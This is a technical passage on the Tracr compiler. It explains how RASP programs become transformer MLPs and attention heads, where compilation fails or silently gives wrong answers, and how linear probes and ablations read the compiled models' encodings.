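| pair at 1.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 51, 50 | 151, 150 |
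| pair at 2.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 51, 50 |
| **output** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

For x = 3, all five pairs have a difference of 1, so the output is 4 − 3 − 1 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. For x = −2, only the constant unit is active, and the output is 4.

The MLP can output negative values because it applies ReLU to the hidden units, not to the final sum. The same test also checks that cubing −2 gives −8.

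The MLP also runs at the BOS position. A numerical variable is normally 0 there, but `one` is 1, so the MLP writes the function's value at 0. This is 0 for squaring, but if f(0) = 5, the MLP writes a 5 at the BOS position, where heads that average the variable need a 0.

### Inputs between and beyond the listed values

The MLP gives an answer for any activation, including those not on the list:

| Input | MLP output | True square |
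|---|---|---|
| 1.98 | 4 | 3.92 |
| 2.4 | 4 | 5.76 |
| 2.495 | 6.5 | 6.23 |
| 2.6 | 9 | 6.76 |
| 4 | 9 | 16 |
| −7 | 4 | 49 |

Any activation from 1.5 to 2.49, such as 1.98, gives exactly 4. This tolerance is much larger than an attention head's rounding errors, and it stops small errors from building up over many layers.

The input 2.495 lies on the ramp below 2.5, where the step pair outputs 0.5. The MLP adds half of the jump of 5 and returns 6.5, which is not the square of any listed value. This is close to the square of 2.495 only because that square is also about halfway between 4 and 9. For the same input, an MLP for a function that returns 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones would return 0.5.

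The output stays constant beyond the ends of the list. Inputs of 4 and 400 both give 9 because they are above the last threshold, and every input below −1.51 gives 4.

The buckets cause an error when a correct activation is missing from the list, like the share of 2/5 in `share_l`. The threshold between its listed neighbours, 1/3 and 1/2, is 5/12, or about 0.417, so 2/5 falls into the bucket for 1/3. If the program multiplies the share by 100 to get a percentage, the model returns 33.3 instead of 40.

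Tracr also builds no bucket for listed values on which the function fails. One of the repository's tests applies 1/x to the value set {0, 1, 2, 3}, and Tracr builds buckets only for 1, 2 and 3. An activation of 0 would fall into the lowest bucket, and the model would return 1 with no sign of an error.

### What universal approximation guarantees

In the repository's documentation, Lindner and colleagues attribute the method to the theory of universal approximation. *Universal Approximation Theorem*, an online appendix on the subject, gives a version of the theorem that Hornik published in 1991. According to this theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given enough hidden units. To make the result plausible, the appendix uses functions of one number and "binary neurons", which output 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Tracr's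 step pairs imitate these neurons in a network that has only ReLU units.

Binary neurons suffice for the theorem because a staircase with narrow enough steps stays close to any continuous curve. For example, spacing the listed values 1/30 apart keeps the error in x² to about 0.1 for x between −2 and 3. This takes 151 values and 301 hidden units, and halving the error takes roughly twice as many of each.

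Tracr uses the same staircase to compute a function exactly at every value in a finite set, provided that the values are far enough apart. The set fixes the steps, so Tracr doesn't refine them to reduce the error. The function doesn't have to be continuous, since a function on a finite set is just a table of results. The construction doesn't guarantee accuracy between the listed values. For example, the output for 2.4 would be 4 for any function with f(2) = 4, whatever f(2.4) is.

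A staircase is also not the only piecewise linear function that passes through the required points. Connecting them directly with straight lines gives a chain of five segments for the squares from −2 to 3:

4 − 3 · ReLU(x + 2) + 2 · ReLU(x + 1) + 2 · ReLU(x) + 2 · ReLU(x − 1) + 2 · ReLU(x − 2)

This takes six hidden units, including one for the constant 4, instead of 11. According to lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024), a network whose input is a single number gains one linear region for each hidden unit. Tracr's staircase has 11 regions, six flat stretches and five ramps, so it needs all ten of its step units.

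The two constructions treat inexact inputs differently. For 2.98, the chain returns 8.9, which is closer to the square of 2.98, but the staircase returns 9, which is the right answer if 2.98 is a 3 with a small error. For the missing share of 2/5, the chain would return the correct 40 percent. Tracr always uses the staircase, which suits variables that can take only the listed values, such as counts. The chain suits variables that can take any value in a range.

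### How steep to make the steps

The programmer can change L with the compiler option `mlp_exactness`. A larger value makes the ramps narrower, so fewer activations end up on them. It also allows the listed values to lie closer together. At v_j, the next step must still be at 0, so the ramp below t_j must not begin before v_j:

v_j ≤ t_j − 1/L

Since t_j lies halfway to the next value, neighbouring values must be at least 2/L apart, or 0.02 with the default L of 100. Whole numbers meet this condition easily, but selector widths can violate it. To count w positions, Tracr first computes the fraction 1/(1 + w) with an attention head and then converts it into w with a staircase. These fractions are closer together near 0, so Tracr loses precision for large counts.

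If the gap is too small, even an exact input gives a wrong output. With `mlp_exactness` set to 1, the ramp below 2.5 runs from 1.5 to 2.5. An input of 2 lies in the middle of that ramp, so the squaring MLP returns 4 + 0.5 · 5 = 6.5 instead of 4. For whole numbers, any setting of 2 or more avoids this.

Very large values of L cause a different problem, because the hidden activations grow in proportion to L while the useful information is always a difference of 1 between two of them. With L = 10,000,000 and x = 3, the pair at −1.5 should have activations of 45,000,001 and 45,000,000. In this range, 32-bit floats can represent only multiples of 4, so both activations become 45,000,000 and the step disappears.

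At lower precision, even the default can fail. Between 256 and 512, the 16-bit format that Google's TPU chips use for matrix multiplication can represent only even numbers. The activations 451 and 450 in the table above would become 452 and 450, and 351 and 350 would become 352 and 350. The first two jumps would therefore count double, and the square of 3 would come out as 4 − 6 − 2 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 5. With L = 10, none of the activations would exceed 46, and the same chip would return 9.

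The compiler's documentation describes the same trade-off. Larger values should approximate the function better, but the large weights can cause numerical problems, so the documentation recommends values between 1 and 100. The default is at the upper end of this range, and values at the lower end are too small for whole numbers.

### The four kinds of Map

Both the input and the output of a Map can be categorical or numerical, so Tracr has four ways of building one. Here k is the number of values in the input's value set:

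| Input | Output | Method | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| numerical | numerical | staircase | 2k − 1 |
| numerical | categorical | staircase of one-hot vectors | 2k − 1 |
| categorical | numerical | lookup table | 1 |
| categorical | categorical | lookup table | one per output value |

**Numerical to categorical.** A program needs this kind of Map whenever it calculates a number and then uses it in a selector. It is also what the programmer gets by writing a comparison such as `count > 2` without an annotation. Tracr uses the same step pairs as before but replaces each result f(v_j) with the corresponding one-hot vector e_f(v_j):

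g(x) = e_f(v_1) + Σ_j (e_f(v_(j+1)) − e_f(v_j)) · s_j(x)

Each step now removes one unit vector and adds the next. To square the integers from −2 to 3, the MLP uses four output dimensions, one each for 0, 1, 4 and 9. For an input of 0, the output starts as the vector for 4, changes to the vector for 1 at the −1.5 step, and changes to the vector for 0 at the −0.5 step. The final output is 1 in the dimension for 0 and 0 in the others.

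On a ramp, the swap is incomplete, so the input 2.495 produces 0.5 in both the dimension for 4 and the dimension for 9. If an attention head uses this vector as a query for 4, a matching position scores 50 instead of 100. BOS also scores 50, so the head splits its attention between BOS and the matching position.

An MLP that maps a categorical input to a numerical output needs no thresholds, because the input is one-hot. As with `is_x` in the `frac_prevs` model, a single hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the input dimensions, with the function's results as weights. For the squares of 0 to 5, the weights are 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. The unit then applies ReLU to the sum, which incorrectly turns any negative result into zero.

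**Categorical to categorical.** This MLP is also a lookup table, with one hidden unit for each possible output. If the inputs are −2 to 3 and the function is again the square, the unit for 4 has a weight of 1 from each of the dimensions for −2 and 2, so it outputs 1 if either is active.

Lookup tables don't use `mlp_exactness`, so they are exact for clean inputs at any setting of it. But unlike a staircase, they don't correct errors in their inputs. If the dimension for 3 holds 0.98 instead of 1, the table of squares returns 8.82 instead of 9.

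Tracr's tables are easy to construct because one-hot vectors never overlap, but they need a separate dimension for every input value. In *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) also construct MLPs by hand that map keys to values, but they aim to store as many facts as possible per parameter. They prove that their MLPs are correct, and their construction reaches the theoretical limit of efficiency for some embeddings (the vectors that represent the keys and values). They want to explain how trained transformers store facts in their MLP layers, while Tracr's tables only have to be correct and easy to read.

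### Functions of two variables

For a function of two categorical s-ops, a SequenceMap, Tracr extends the lookup table to pairs of values. It creates a hidden unit for every combination of a value i of the first s-op and a value j of the second:

h_ij = ReLU(x_i + y_j − 1)

If both dimensions are active, the unit outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one or neither is active, the sum is 0 or −1 and the unit outputs 0. The second layer then assigns a result to each pair, so the programmer can use any function. Two counts from 0 to 5 require 36 hidden units, and two counts from 0 to 100 require 10,201. Lindner and colleagues point out that programmers can build functions of three or more variables from SequenceMaps step by step.

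Two numerical s-ops have no separate dimensions that could mark a pair of values. For them, Tracr offers only the LinearSequenceMap, which computes a weighted sum p · x + q · y with fixed factors p and q. It needs four hidden units:

ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y), ReLU(−y)

For any number x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. If x is positive, the second term is 0, and if x is negative, the first term is 0 and the second restores the sign. The pair thus carries the number through the nonlinearity unchanged, and the second layer computes

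p · (ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) + q · (ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y))

In one of the repository's tests, the factors are −2 and −0.5 and the inputs are 4 and 1. The hidden activations are 4, 0, 1 and 0, and the output is −8 − 0.5 = −8.5. The test suite also uses the same variable for both inputs, so with factors of 1 and 2, an input of 1 gives 3.

A LinearSequenceMap doesn't depend on `mlp_exactness`. Because it has no buckets, it passes on any error in its inputs. If x is too high by 0.01 and p is 5, the output is too high by 0.05.

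A weighted sum can't multiply two variables, but a programmer can get a product indirectly, because

x · y = (x + y)² / 4 − (x − y)² / 4

Two LinearSequenceMaps compute the sum and the difference, two Maps square them and divide by 4, and a third LinearSequenceMap subtracts the results. This takes three MLP layers in sequence, and the value sets must contain every possible sum and difference.

### The bracket balance

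The repository's bracket program, `pair_balance`, uses a LinearSequenceMap to subtract the share of closing brackets from the share of opening ones:

```
opens        = rasp.numerical(make_frac_prevs(is_open))
closes       = rasp.numerical(make_frac_prevs(is_close))
pair_balance = rasp.numerical(rasp.LinearSequenceMap(opens, closes, 1, -1))
```

Here `is_open` and `is_close` are numerical s-ops that are 1 at an opening or closing bracket and 0 elsewhere. On the input "a()b(c))", the program gives these values:

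| | a | ( | ) | b | ( | c | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `opens` | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 2/7 | 1/4 |
| `closes` | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 2/7 | 3/8 |
| `pair_balance` | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 0 | −1/8 |

In the compiled model, one MLP can compute `is_open` and `is_close` together, and two heads in the next attention layer can average them. The following MLP subtracts one average from the other. At the last position, its four hidden units hold 1/4, 0, 3/8 and 0, and the output is 1/4 − 3/8 = −1/8.

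The balance is negative wherever the text so far contains more closing than opening brackets. If it is never negative and ends at 0, the brackets match. Dividing the balance by the number of characters doesn't change whether it is negative, zero or positive, so the program can use averages instead of counts.

A larger program in the repository checks whether brackets match by testing where `pair_balance` is below 0. This test is a Map from a numerical to a categorical variable. With a maximum length of 5, the balance has 27 listed values, so Tracr builds 26 step pairs and a constant unit, for a total of 53 hidden units. The result changes only once, from true to false, at the threshold of −0.025 between the listed values −0.05 and 0. The jumps at the other 25 thresholds are 0, so those pairs have no effect and three hidden units would have been enough.

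This test also gives the right answer for balances that are missing from the list. After "))abc" the balance is −2/5, which falls into the bucket for −1/3. Both numbers are negative, so the test still correctly returns true.

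## Which RASP programs cannot be compiled, and which compile wrongly

Tracr cannot compile some RASP programs, and it compiles others into models whose answers differ from the program's own. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, though they had to modify a few of the programs. They state that a programmer can rewrite any RASP program to fit the compiler's restrictions, which usually adds layers or dimensions to the compiled model. Wrong answers are a more serious problem than rejected programs, because Tracr gives no error message for them.

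### Programs that Tracr refuses

The file `validating.py` in Tracr's repository contains the checks that run before compilation. They examine every operation in a program and report all violations in a single error.

Each line in the following table breaks one rule. The variables come from the earlier examples. `count`, `is_x`, `opens` and `closes` are numerical. At each position, `prevs` selects that position and all earlier ones, while `before` selects only the earlier ones.

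| Refused line | Reason |
|---|---|
| `rasp.Select(count, rasp.indices, rasp.Comparison.EQ)` | numerical keys |
| `rasp.Select(rasp.indices, count, rasp.Comparison.EQ)` | numerical queries |
| `rasp.numerical(rasp.Aggregate(prevs, rasp.tokens == "x", default=0))` | categorical input, numerical output |
| `rasp.numerical(rasp.Aggregate(before, is_x, default=-1))` | numerical default other than 0 |
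| `rasp.numerical(rasp.SequenceMap(lambda x, y: x * y, opens, closes))` | nonlinear function of two numerical s-ops |
| `rasp.numerical(rasp.Aggregate(prevs, count, default=0))` | average of values other than 0 and 1 |

**Numerical keys and queries.** The simplest solution is to make `count` categorical from the start. This takes more dimensions, but the staircase that produces `count` stays the same size. If the program also needs the count as a magnitude, a Map with one hidden unit can supply it.

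Averages and weighted sums of numerical s-ops have to be numerical, so they need a Map to convert them to categorical variables. This conversion can take a lot of computation if there are many possible values, as there are for the bracket balance.

**Different encodings in an aggregate.** In the third line of the table, the comparison `rasp.tokens == "x"` is categorical because it has no annotation, while the average is numerical. Wrapping the comparison in `rasp.numerical` fixes this and saves a dimension. The error message for this case is confusing because it gives the output's encoding as the input's and vice versa.

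A program that copies a count from one position to another also has to use categorical encoding. If both the count and the aggregate are numerical, their encodings match, but Tracr rejects the program because a count can be greater than 1. It does so even if the selector picks only one position and there is nothing to average.

**Other defaults.** A default of −1 would be useful for distinguishing a position with no earlier letters from one whose earlier letters include no "x". Tracr refuses it, and it also refuses a numerical aggregate if the programmer leaves out `default=0`, because RASP's own default is `None`. The programmer can get the same result with a second head that averages a constant 1:

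```
ones   = rasp.numerical(rasp.Map(lambda t: 1, rasp.tokens))
share  = rasp.numerical(rasp.Aggregate(before, is_x, default=0))
some   = rasp.numerical(rasp.Aggregate(before, ones, default=0))
filler = rasp.numerical(rasp.LinearSequenceMap(ones, some, -1, 1))
result = rasp.numerical(rasp.LinearSequenceMap(share, filler, 1, 1))
```

The average of `ones` is 1 where the selector picks at least one position and 0 elsewhere, so `filler` is −1 at positions that select nothing and 0 elsewhere. On the input x, a, c, x, `share` is 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and `result` is −1, 1, 1/2, 1/3. This version needs one more attention head, nine more hidden units, four more dimensions and two more layers, one of them an idle attention layer.

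**Products.** Tracr applies the rule for two numerical s-ops to every SequenceMap, even one that only adds them. Programmers must therefore write a sum as a LinearSequenceMap instead of using a plus sign. For a product, they can either make both variables categorical or use the formula with the squares of the sum and the difference:

| Range of both counts | Hidden units for a table of all pairs | Hidden units with squares |
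|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 36 | 54 |
| 0 to 100 | 10,201 | 814 |

The squares take two more MLP layers and are reliable only for counts, because the value sets for shares are incomplete. With a maximum length of 5, two shares of 2/5 add up to 0.8, which is not in the list of sums. The MLP treats 0.8 as 5/6, so the product comes out as 0.174 instead of 0.16.

Tracr cannot compile a program that uses only `indices` and never `tokens`, such as one that multiplies each position by 3. Compilation fails late, when Tracr builds the input stage and there is no node for `tokens`. The programmer can add `ones` to the result with a weight of 0, which brings `tokens` into the program without changing the output.

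Tracr does not support selectors joined with `and` or `or`. The RASP paper's sorting program uses such selectors to order duplicates. Lindner and colleagues instead add a small multiple of the position to each sorting key, so that no two keys are equal.

### Why averages are limited to 0 and 1

Tracr applies the rule about averages while working out value sets, in `basis_inference.py`, rather than in the checks that run before compilation. According to a comment there, the method doesn't work for arbitrary values, but most examples only average binary variables. The attention head could average any numbers, but Tracr lacks a correct list of the possible averages.

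Such a list would be long. The average of up to five digits from 0 to 9 can take 91 values, and the average of up to 100 digits can take 27,397.

A programmer can avoid the problem by splitting each number into binary digits, averaging each digit separately and adding the averages with the right weights. Numbers from 1 to 3 need two digits:

```
high = rasp.numerical(rasp.Map(lambda t: t // 2, rasp.tokens))
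low  = rasp.numerical(rasp.Map(lambda t: t % 2, rasp.tokens))
avg_high = rasp.numerical(rasp.Aggregate(prevs, high, default=0))
avg_low  = rasp.numerical(rasp.Aggregate(prevs, low, default=0))
mean = rasp.numerical(rasp.LinearSequenceMap(avg_high, avg_low, 2, 1))
```

On the input 3, 1, 2, `high` and `low` each average 2/3 over the three positions, so the result is 2 · 2/3 + 2/3 = 2, the correct mean. Numbers up to 255 would need eight heads and seven weighted sums.

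Tracr's test for binary values also accepts some values that aren't binary. It converts each listed value to a whole number with Python's `int` and checks whether the result is 0 or 1. Since `int` drops everything after the decimal point, any value strictly between −1 and 2 passes, including 0.75, 1.9 and −0.5.

This gap makes it possible to average the numbers 1 to 3 with only one head. Dividing them by 4 gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which all pass. The head then averages these values correctly, and a weighted sum multiplies the result by 4. However, Tracr computes the wrong value set for the averages. It divides each listed value by each possible length, as it does for 0 and 1, so the average of 0.25 and 0.75 is on the list only because 0.5 is also an input. A later Map can therefore use the wrong bucket.

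### Averages of categorical values

The compile function's documentation warns that Tracr cannot detect some unsupported features in advance and that they can cause silent errors. The main example in `validating.py` is a categorical aggregate that has to average several different values. Whether this happens depends on the input, so the repository provides a second check, `dynamic_validate`, which runs the program on an example input. The compiler doesn't run this check, so users have to call it themselves.

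Suppose a program selects every position and aggregates the tokens without a numerical annotation. On the input 1, 1, 2, 4, the RASP program returns the mean, 2. The compiled model averages the one-hot vectors, which gives 1/2 in the dimension for 1 and 1/4 in each of the dimensions for 2 and 4. The output stage picks the largest activation, so the model returns 1, the most frequent value, instead of the mean.

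`dynamic_validate` misses this error because it only checks whether every result of the aggregate also occurs among its inputs, on the assumption that such a result was copied. The mean of 2 passes because the input contains a 2. For the input 1, 2, 3, 4, the mean is 2.5, and the check correctly reports a problem.

If a Map to a numerical variable follows the aggregate, the model can give the right answer after all. For the input 1, 2, 3, 4 and a function that returns its input unchanged, the lookup table computes

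1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 2 + 1/4 · 3 + 1/4 · 4 = 2.5

But if the function squares its input, the model returns the mean of the squares (7.5) instead of the square of the mean (6.25). In general, applying the function before averaging gives the same result as applying it afterward only if the function is linear.

`dynamic_validate` and the compiler can also give different results for numerical averages. `dynamic_validate` reports an average of 0.25 and 0.75 as unsupported, but the compiler accepts it. If no letter in the example occurs twice, every count is 1, so `dynamic_validate` accepts an average of `count`, but the compiler rejects the same program.

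A categorical aggregate can also compile wrongly without averaging. When its selector picks nothing, RASP returns `None`, but the compiled model writes a vector of zeros. If the aggregate is the final s-op, all dimensions tie and the output stage returns the first value on the list. For example, with the vocabulary a, b, c and x, a program that moves every letter one place to the right would return "a" at the first position. The repository's tests skip positions where the expected output is `None`.

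### Shares that are missing from the list

The value set for an average of a 0/1 variable lacks every share with a numerator above 1, such as 2/3. The omissions soon outnumber the listed values:

| Maximum length | Possible shares | Listed by Tracr |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 10 | 33 | 11 |
| 100 | 3,045 | 101 |

There is nothing on the list between 1/2 and 1. This breaks a simple program that tests whether more than half of the letters so far are an "x":

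```
majority = rasp.Map(lambda p: p > 0.5, frac_prevs)
```

The function returns false for 1/2 and true for 1, so the MLP switches between them at the midpoint, 0.75. On the input x, x, a, the shares are 1, 1 and 2/3. The program returns true at all three positions, but the model returns true, true and false. For an input of 100 letters, the final answer is wrong if 51 to 74 of them are "x".

The method of the bracket program avoids this error. It uses two averages and tests only the sign of their difference:

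```
is_other = rasp.numerical(rasp.tokens != "x")
others   = rasp.numerical(rasp.Aggregate(prevs, is_other, default=0))
margin   = rasp.numerical(rasp.LinearSequenceMap(others, frac_prevs, 1, -1))
majority = rasp.Map(lambda d: d < 0, margin)
```

After x, x, a, `margin` is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. As with the bracket balance, the test gives the right answer even for margins that are missing from the value set. For a maximum length of 5, this version needs a second head, and its test needs 53 hidden units, compared with 11 in the faulty version.

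So a program can pass a test on some inputs and fail on others that look similar. The faulty version gives the right answer for an input with three "x"s among four letters, because 3/4 is exactly at the threshold, where the step is already complete.

### Negative numbers

A Map from a categorical to a numerical variable turns every negative result into 0, because of the ReLU in its lookup table. For the tokens 1, 2 and 3, the program

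```
rasp.numerical(rasp.Map(lambda t: 2 - t, rasp.tokens))
```

should return 1, 0 and −1, but the model returns 1, 0 and 0. The repository's unit tests for this component don't reveal the error, because all their expected results are positive.

The error can combine with the gap in the test for binary values. A natural way to measure bracket balance is to assign 1 to an opening bracket, −1 to a closing bracket and 0 to everything else, and then average. Tracr rejects this program because −1 is not binary. If the programmer uses 0.5 and −0.5, both values pass the test and the program compiles. But ReLU turns −0.5 into 0, so closing brackets add nothing to the average. At the end of "a()b(c))", the model returns 1/8 instead of −1/16.

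Programmers can work around this by computing the positive and negative parts in separate Maps and subtracting one from the other with a LinearSequenceMap. This adds an MLP layer. Maps with a numerical input don't have the problem.

### Values left at the BOS position

A Map with a numerical input writes the function's value for 0 at the BOS position. If a later head averages the result, every position that selects nothing gets this value instead of the default.

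The following program marks positions where no "x" has occurred yet and computes the share of marked positions among the earlier ones:

```
no_x_yet = rasp.numerical(rasp.Map(lambda p: 1 if p == 0 else 0, frac_prevs))
share    = rasp.numerical(rasp.Aggregate(before, no_x_yet, default=0))
```

On the input a, x, c, `no_x_yet` is 1, 0, 0, and `share` should be 0, 1, 1/2. But `frac_prevs` is 0 at the BOS position, so the MLP writes a 1 there. The first letter has no earlier letters to select, so it attends to BOS and gets this 1 instead of 0. The model returns 1, 1, 1/2.

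Maps from numerical to categorical variables cause a larger error if the program uses the result as keys. Such a Map always writes a one-hot vector at the BOS position, since even a result of 0 has its own dimension. Suppose that `no_x_yet` is categorical, a selector matches positions with equal values, and the letter "a" and the BOS position both have the value 1. When "a" is the query, its own position scores 100 for the match, while BOS scores 150 because it gets 100 for the match in addition to its usual 50. BOS therefore takes practically all the attention away from the matching letter.

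Tracr guards against this when it counts positions. The selector-width component includes a hidden unit that removes anything the count writes at the BOS position. A categorical count is therefore safe to use as keys, but a numerical count converted by a Map is not.

Programmers can clean the result of a Map themselves by combining it with a categorical constant derived from the tokens:

```
flag   = rasp.Map(lambda p: 1 if p == 0 else 0, frac_prevs)
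always = rasp.Map(lambda t: 1, rasp.tokens)
clean  = rasp.SequenceMap(lambda f, a: f, flag, always)
```

The MLP for a SequenceMap writes a value only where both inputs are present. The lookup table for `always` covers only ordinary tokens, so `always` is absent at the BOS position. `clean` is therefore empty there and equals `flag` everywhere else. Computing `clean` this way takes two hidden units and usually another MLP layer.

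### Which limits could be removed

Small changes to the compiler would remove some of these limits. For example, the attention component already supports other defaults. A second hidden unit for negative results would fix the lookup table, and a LinearSequenceMap already uses two units this way to carry a number of either sign. The unit that cleans up after a count could also clean up after a Map.

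Completing the list of shares would be harder, because the MLP's staircase is exact only if the shares are far enough apart. With the default steepness, the gaps must be at least 0.02. The closest shares for a maximum length of n are 1/(n(n − 1)) apart, so a complete list would work exactly only up to a maximum length of 7. For a maximum length of 100, `mlp_exactness` would have to be at least 19,800, far above the recommended maximum of 100, and each Map would need 6,089 hidden units.

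The rule against numerical keys and queries comes from using a single direction per variable. If the stream also contained the square of each key, a head could find the key equal to a query q, because the score 2qk − k² is highest at k = q and at least 1 lower at every other whole number. But this wouldn't work for a selector such as ≤, which needs the same score at every selected position.

Softmax makes a head return averages instead of sums. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained restricted transformers and then translated them into readable programs. Their heads for numerical variables add up the selected values without dividing by the number of values, but this means the heads no longer use standard softmax attention. A head can then count positions by summing a constant 1, and sums of 0/1 variables are always whole numbers, so there are no fractions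 to list.

Other limits come from RASP. A selector either picks a position or doesn't, so one head can't give recent letters more weight than distant ones, although a trained head can. A RASP program also has a fixed number of steps. RASP programs can run on inputs of any length, but the compiler requires a finite vocabulary and a maximum length so that it can list values and give each position its own dimension.

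Shaw and colleagues (2025) address the fixed number of steps with *ALTA*, a programming language and compiler inspired by RASP and Tracr. ALTA supports loops and can compile programs into Universal Transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. Shaw and colleagues used it to build transformers that add numbers or determine whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, with algorithms that don't depend on the input length. Lindner and colleagues mention a more general design by Giannou and colleagues (2023), which can in principle carry out any computation. Lindner and colleagues note that this design is purely theoretical, so its practical advantages and drawbacks compared with RASP are unclear.

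## What an interpreter sees

Lindner and colleagues name linear probes among the tools researchers could test on compiled models. For numerical variables, much of this testing can be done without an experiment, because the result follows from the encoding. Most of the calculations below use a count from 0 to 5, with all six values equally frequent.

### Linear probes

A linear probe for a number is a linear regression. The researcher collects activation vectors x_i from one layer and the true values of the variable, then fits a weight vector p and a constant b so that x_i · p + b is as close as possible to those values. For a numerical variable with direction u, the solution p = u and b = 0 fits the values exactly, whatever else the residual stream contains.

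A perfect fit doesn't prove that the variable is numerical, though. Regression recovers a categorical count just as exactly, with the weights 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on its six dimensions. A perfect fit also doesn't prove that the model has already computed the variable. In the `frac_prevs` model, the first MLP writes `is_x`, but a probe on the input embeddings can already predict it perfectly using `tokens:x`. The same is true of any function of a single letter, since it is a weighted sum of the one-hot dimensions.

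Researchers often ask a probe a yes/no question instead, such as whether the count is 2. A linear yes/no probe answers "yes" if its weighted sum is above 0. On a numerical direction, that sum is α · c + β for a count of c, and the probe would have to satisfy three conditions:

α + β ≤ 0  2α + β > 0  3α + β ≤ 0

Adding the first and third conditions gives 4α + 2β ≤ 0, so 2α + β ≤ 0, which contradicts the second. Therefore, no linear yes/no probe can pick out 2 if 1 and 3 also occur. The same argument applies to every value except the lowest and the highest. If 1, 2 and 3 are the only values and are equally common, a logistic regression learns a slope of 0 and assigns each value a 1/3 probability of being 2.

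High accuracy can hide this failure. With six equally frequent values, the most accurate yes/no probe for "the count is 2" always outputs "no", which is correct 83% of the time.

A multi-class probe computes a separate score for each value and chooses the highest. It is also linear, and it succeeds with these scores:

score_c(x) = c · x − c²/2

For an activation of 2, the scores are:

| Value c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
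|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −2.5 |

The formula works because c · x − c²/2 equals x²/2 − (x − c)²/2. Since x²/2 is the same for every value c, the value closest to the activation x always gets the highest score. The probe divides the direction into intervals with boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and so on, the same thresholds that Tracr uses in its MLPs. Two linear classifiers trained on the same activations can therefore lead an interpreter to opposite conclusions about whether the model represents a count of 2.

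This contrast helps identify the encoding. If the count is categorical, the yes/no probe reads the dimension `count:2`. If regression recovers a variable exactly but yes/no probes fail on its middle values, the variable probably lies along a single direction. Success with yes/no probes is weaker evidence that a variable is categorical, because a probe on the full stream can use other dimensions. For example, the number of letters up to and including the current one is always one more than the position, so a probe can read it from the one-hot `indices`.

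Yes/no probes also work inside an MLP that reads the count. Its hidden layer has a step pair (two units whose difference jumps from 0 to 1) at each threshold. The step at 1.5 minus the step at 2.5 is 1 for a count of 2 and 0 for every other count. This difference is a weighted sum of four hidden units, so a linear probe can find it.

### Two copies of one count

A count appears in the residual stream in two forms. To compute a selector width w, Tracr first uses an attention head that gives BOS the same score as each selected position. The head copies a 1 from BOS and a 0 from everywhere else, so its output is the attention weight of BOS, 1/(1 + w). An MLP then converts this fraction into w, and both values remain in the stream.

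| Count w | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + w) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Best linear estimate of w from 1/(1 + w) | −0.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 1/(1 + w) + w/8 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.583 | 0.625 | 0.7 | 0.792 |

Suppose a researcher probes the stream between the attention head and the MLP, where only the fraction carries information about the count. The fraction determines the count completely, but a linear regression on it explains only 77% of the count's variance for counts from 0 to 5, and 23% for counts from 0 to 100. The researcher might conclude that the head computes the count only roughly and that the MLP completes it. However, a multi-class probe can separate all six fractions in the smaller range, because they still lie in order along a line.

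After the MLP, regression recovers the count exactly from the second form. Yes/no probes, which fail on each form alone, also start to work because they can combine the two. The last row of the table adds one eighth of the count to the fraction, and the sum is below 0.6 only for a count of 2. Similar combinations exist for every other count, because the points (w, 1/(1 + w)) lie on a curve that bends in one direction, so a straight line can separate any one point from the rest.

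In practice, this helps only with small counts. With the best choice of line, the sum for a count of w is lower than the sums for the two neighbouring counts by 1/(w(w + 1)(w + 2)). This difference is 1/24 for a count of 2, but only 1/132,600 for a count of 50, which is too small for most trained probes to detect.

Annotating the count as categorical changes the MLP's output, but the head's output stays numerical. Every compiled program that counts positions therefore contains at least one numerical variable, even if its author didn't ask for one.

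### Zero, mean and swapped activations

The simplest ablation sets an activation to 0, but 0 is also an ordinary value of a numerical variable. If a researcher sets `is_x` to 0 in the `frac_prevs` model, the averaging head averages only zeros, as if the input had no "x", and the output for x, a, c, x changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to four zeros. On an input without an "x", the ablation changes nothing, so a researcher who used only such inputs would conclude that the dimension is unused.

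Another common choice is the variable's mean over a dataset. If a quarter of all letters are "x", the mean of `is_x` is 0.25, a value the program never produces for a letter. The head then returns 0.25 at every position. If a count between 0 and 5 has a mean of 2.5, the mean is not a possible count either. An MLP that squares the count returns 9 for it, because 2.5 lies exactly on the threshold and goes in the bucket for 3.

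The two forms of the count respond very differently to the same ablation:

| Overwritten variable | Count after zero ablation | Count after mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1/(1 + w) | 5 | 1.83 |

The fraction is never 0 in normal operation. If a researcher sets it to 0, it falls into the lowest bucket, the one for 1/6, and the MLP returns the highest possible count, 5. If the researcher sets it to its mean, 0.408, it lands on the ramp between the buckets for 1/3 and 1/2, and the MLP returns a mixture of 2 and 1. "Removing the count" can thus mean a count of 0, 1.83, 2.5 or 5.

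Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, discuss such choices for trained language models. They note an earlier criticism that zero is an arbitrary point in these models, and they regard mean ablation and resample ablation (which inserts the activation from another input) as more principled. Both methods keep activations closer to their usual range and delete only the information that varies between inputs.

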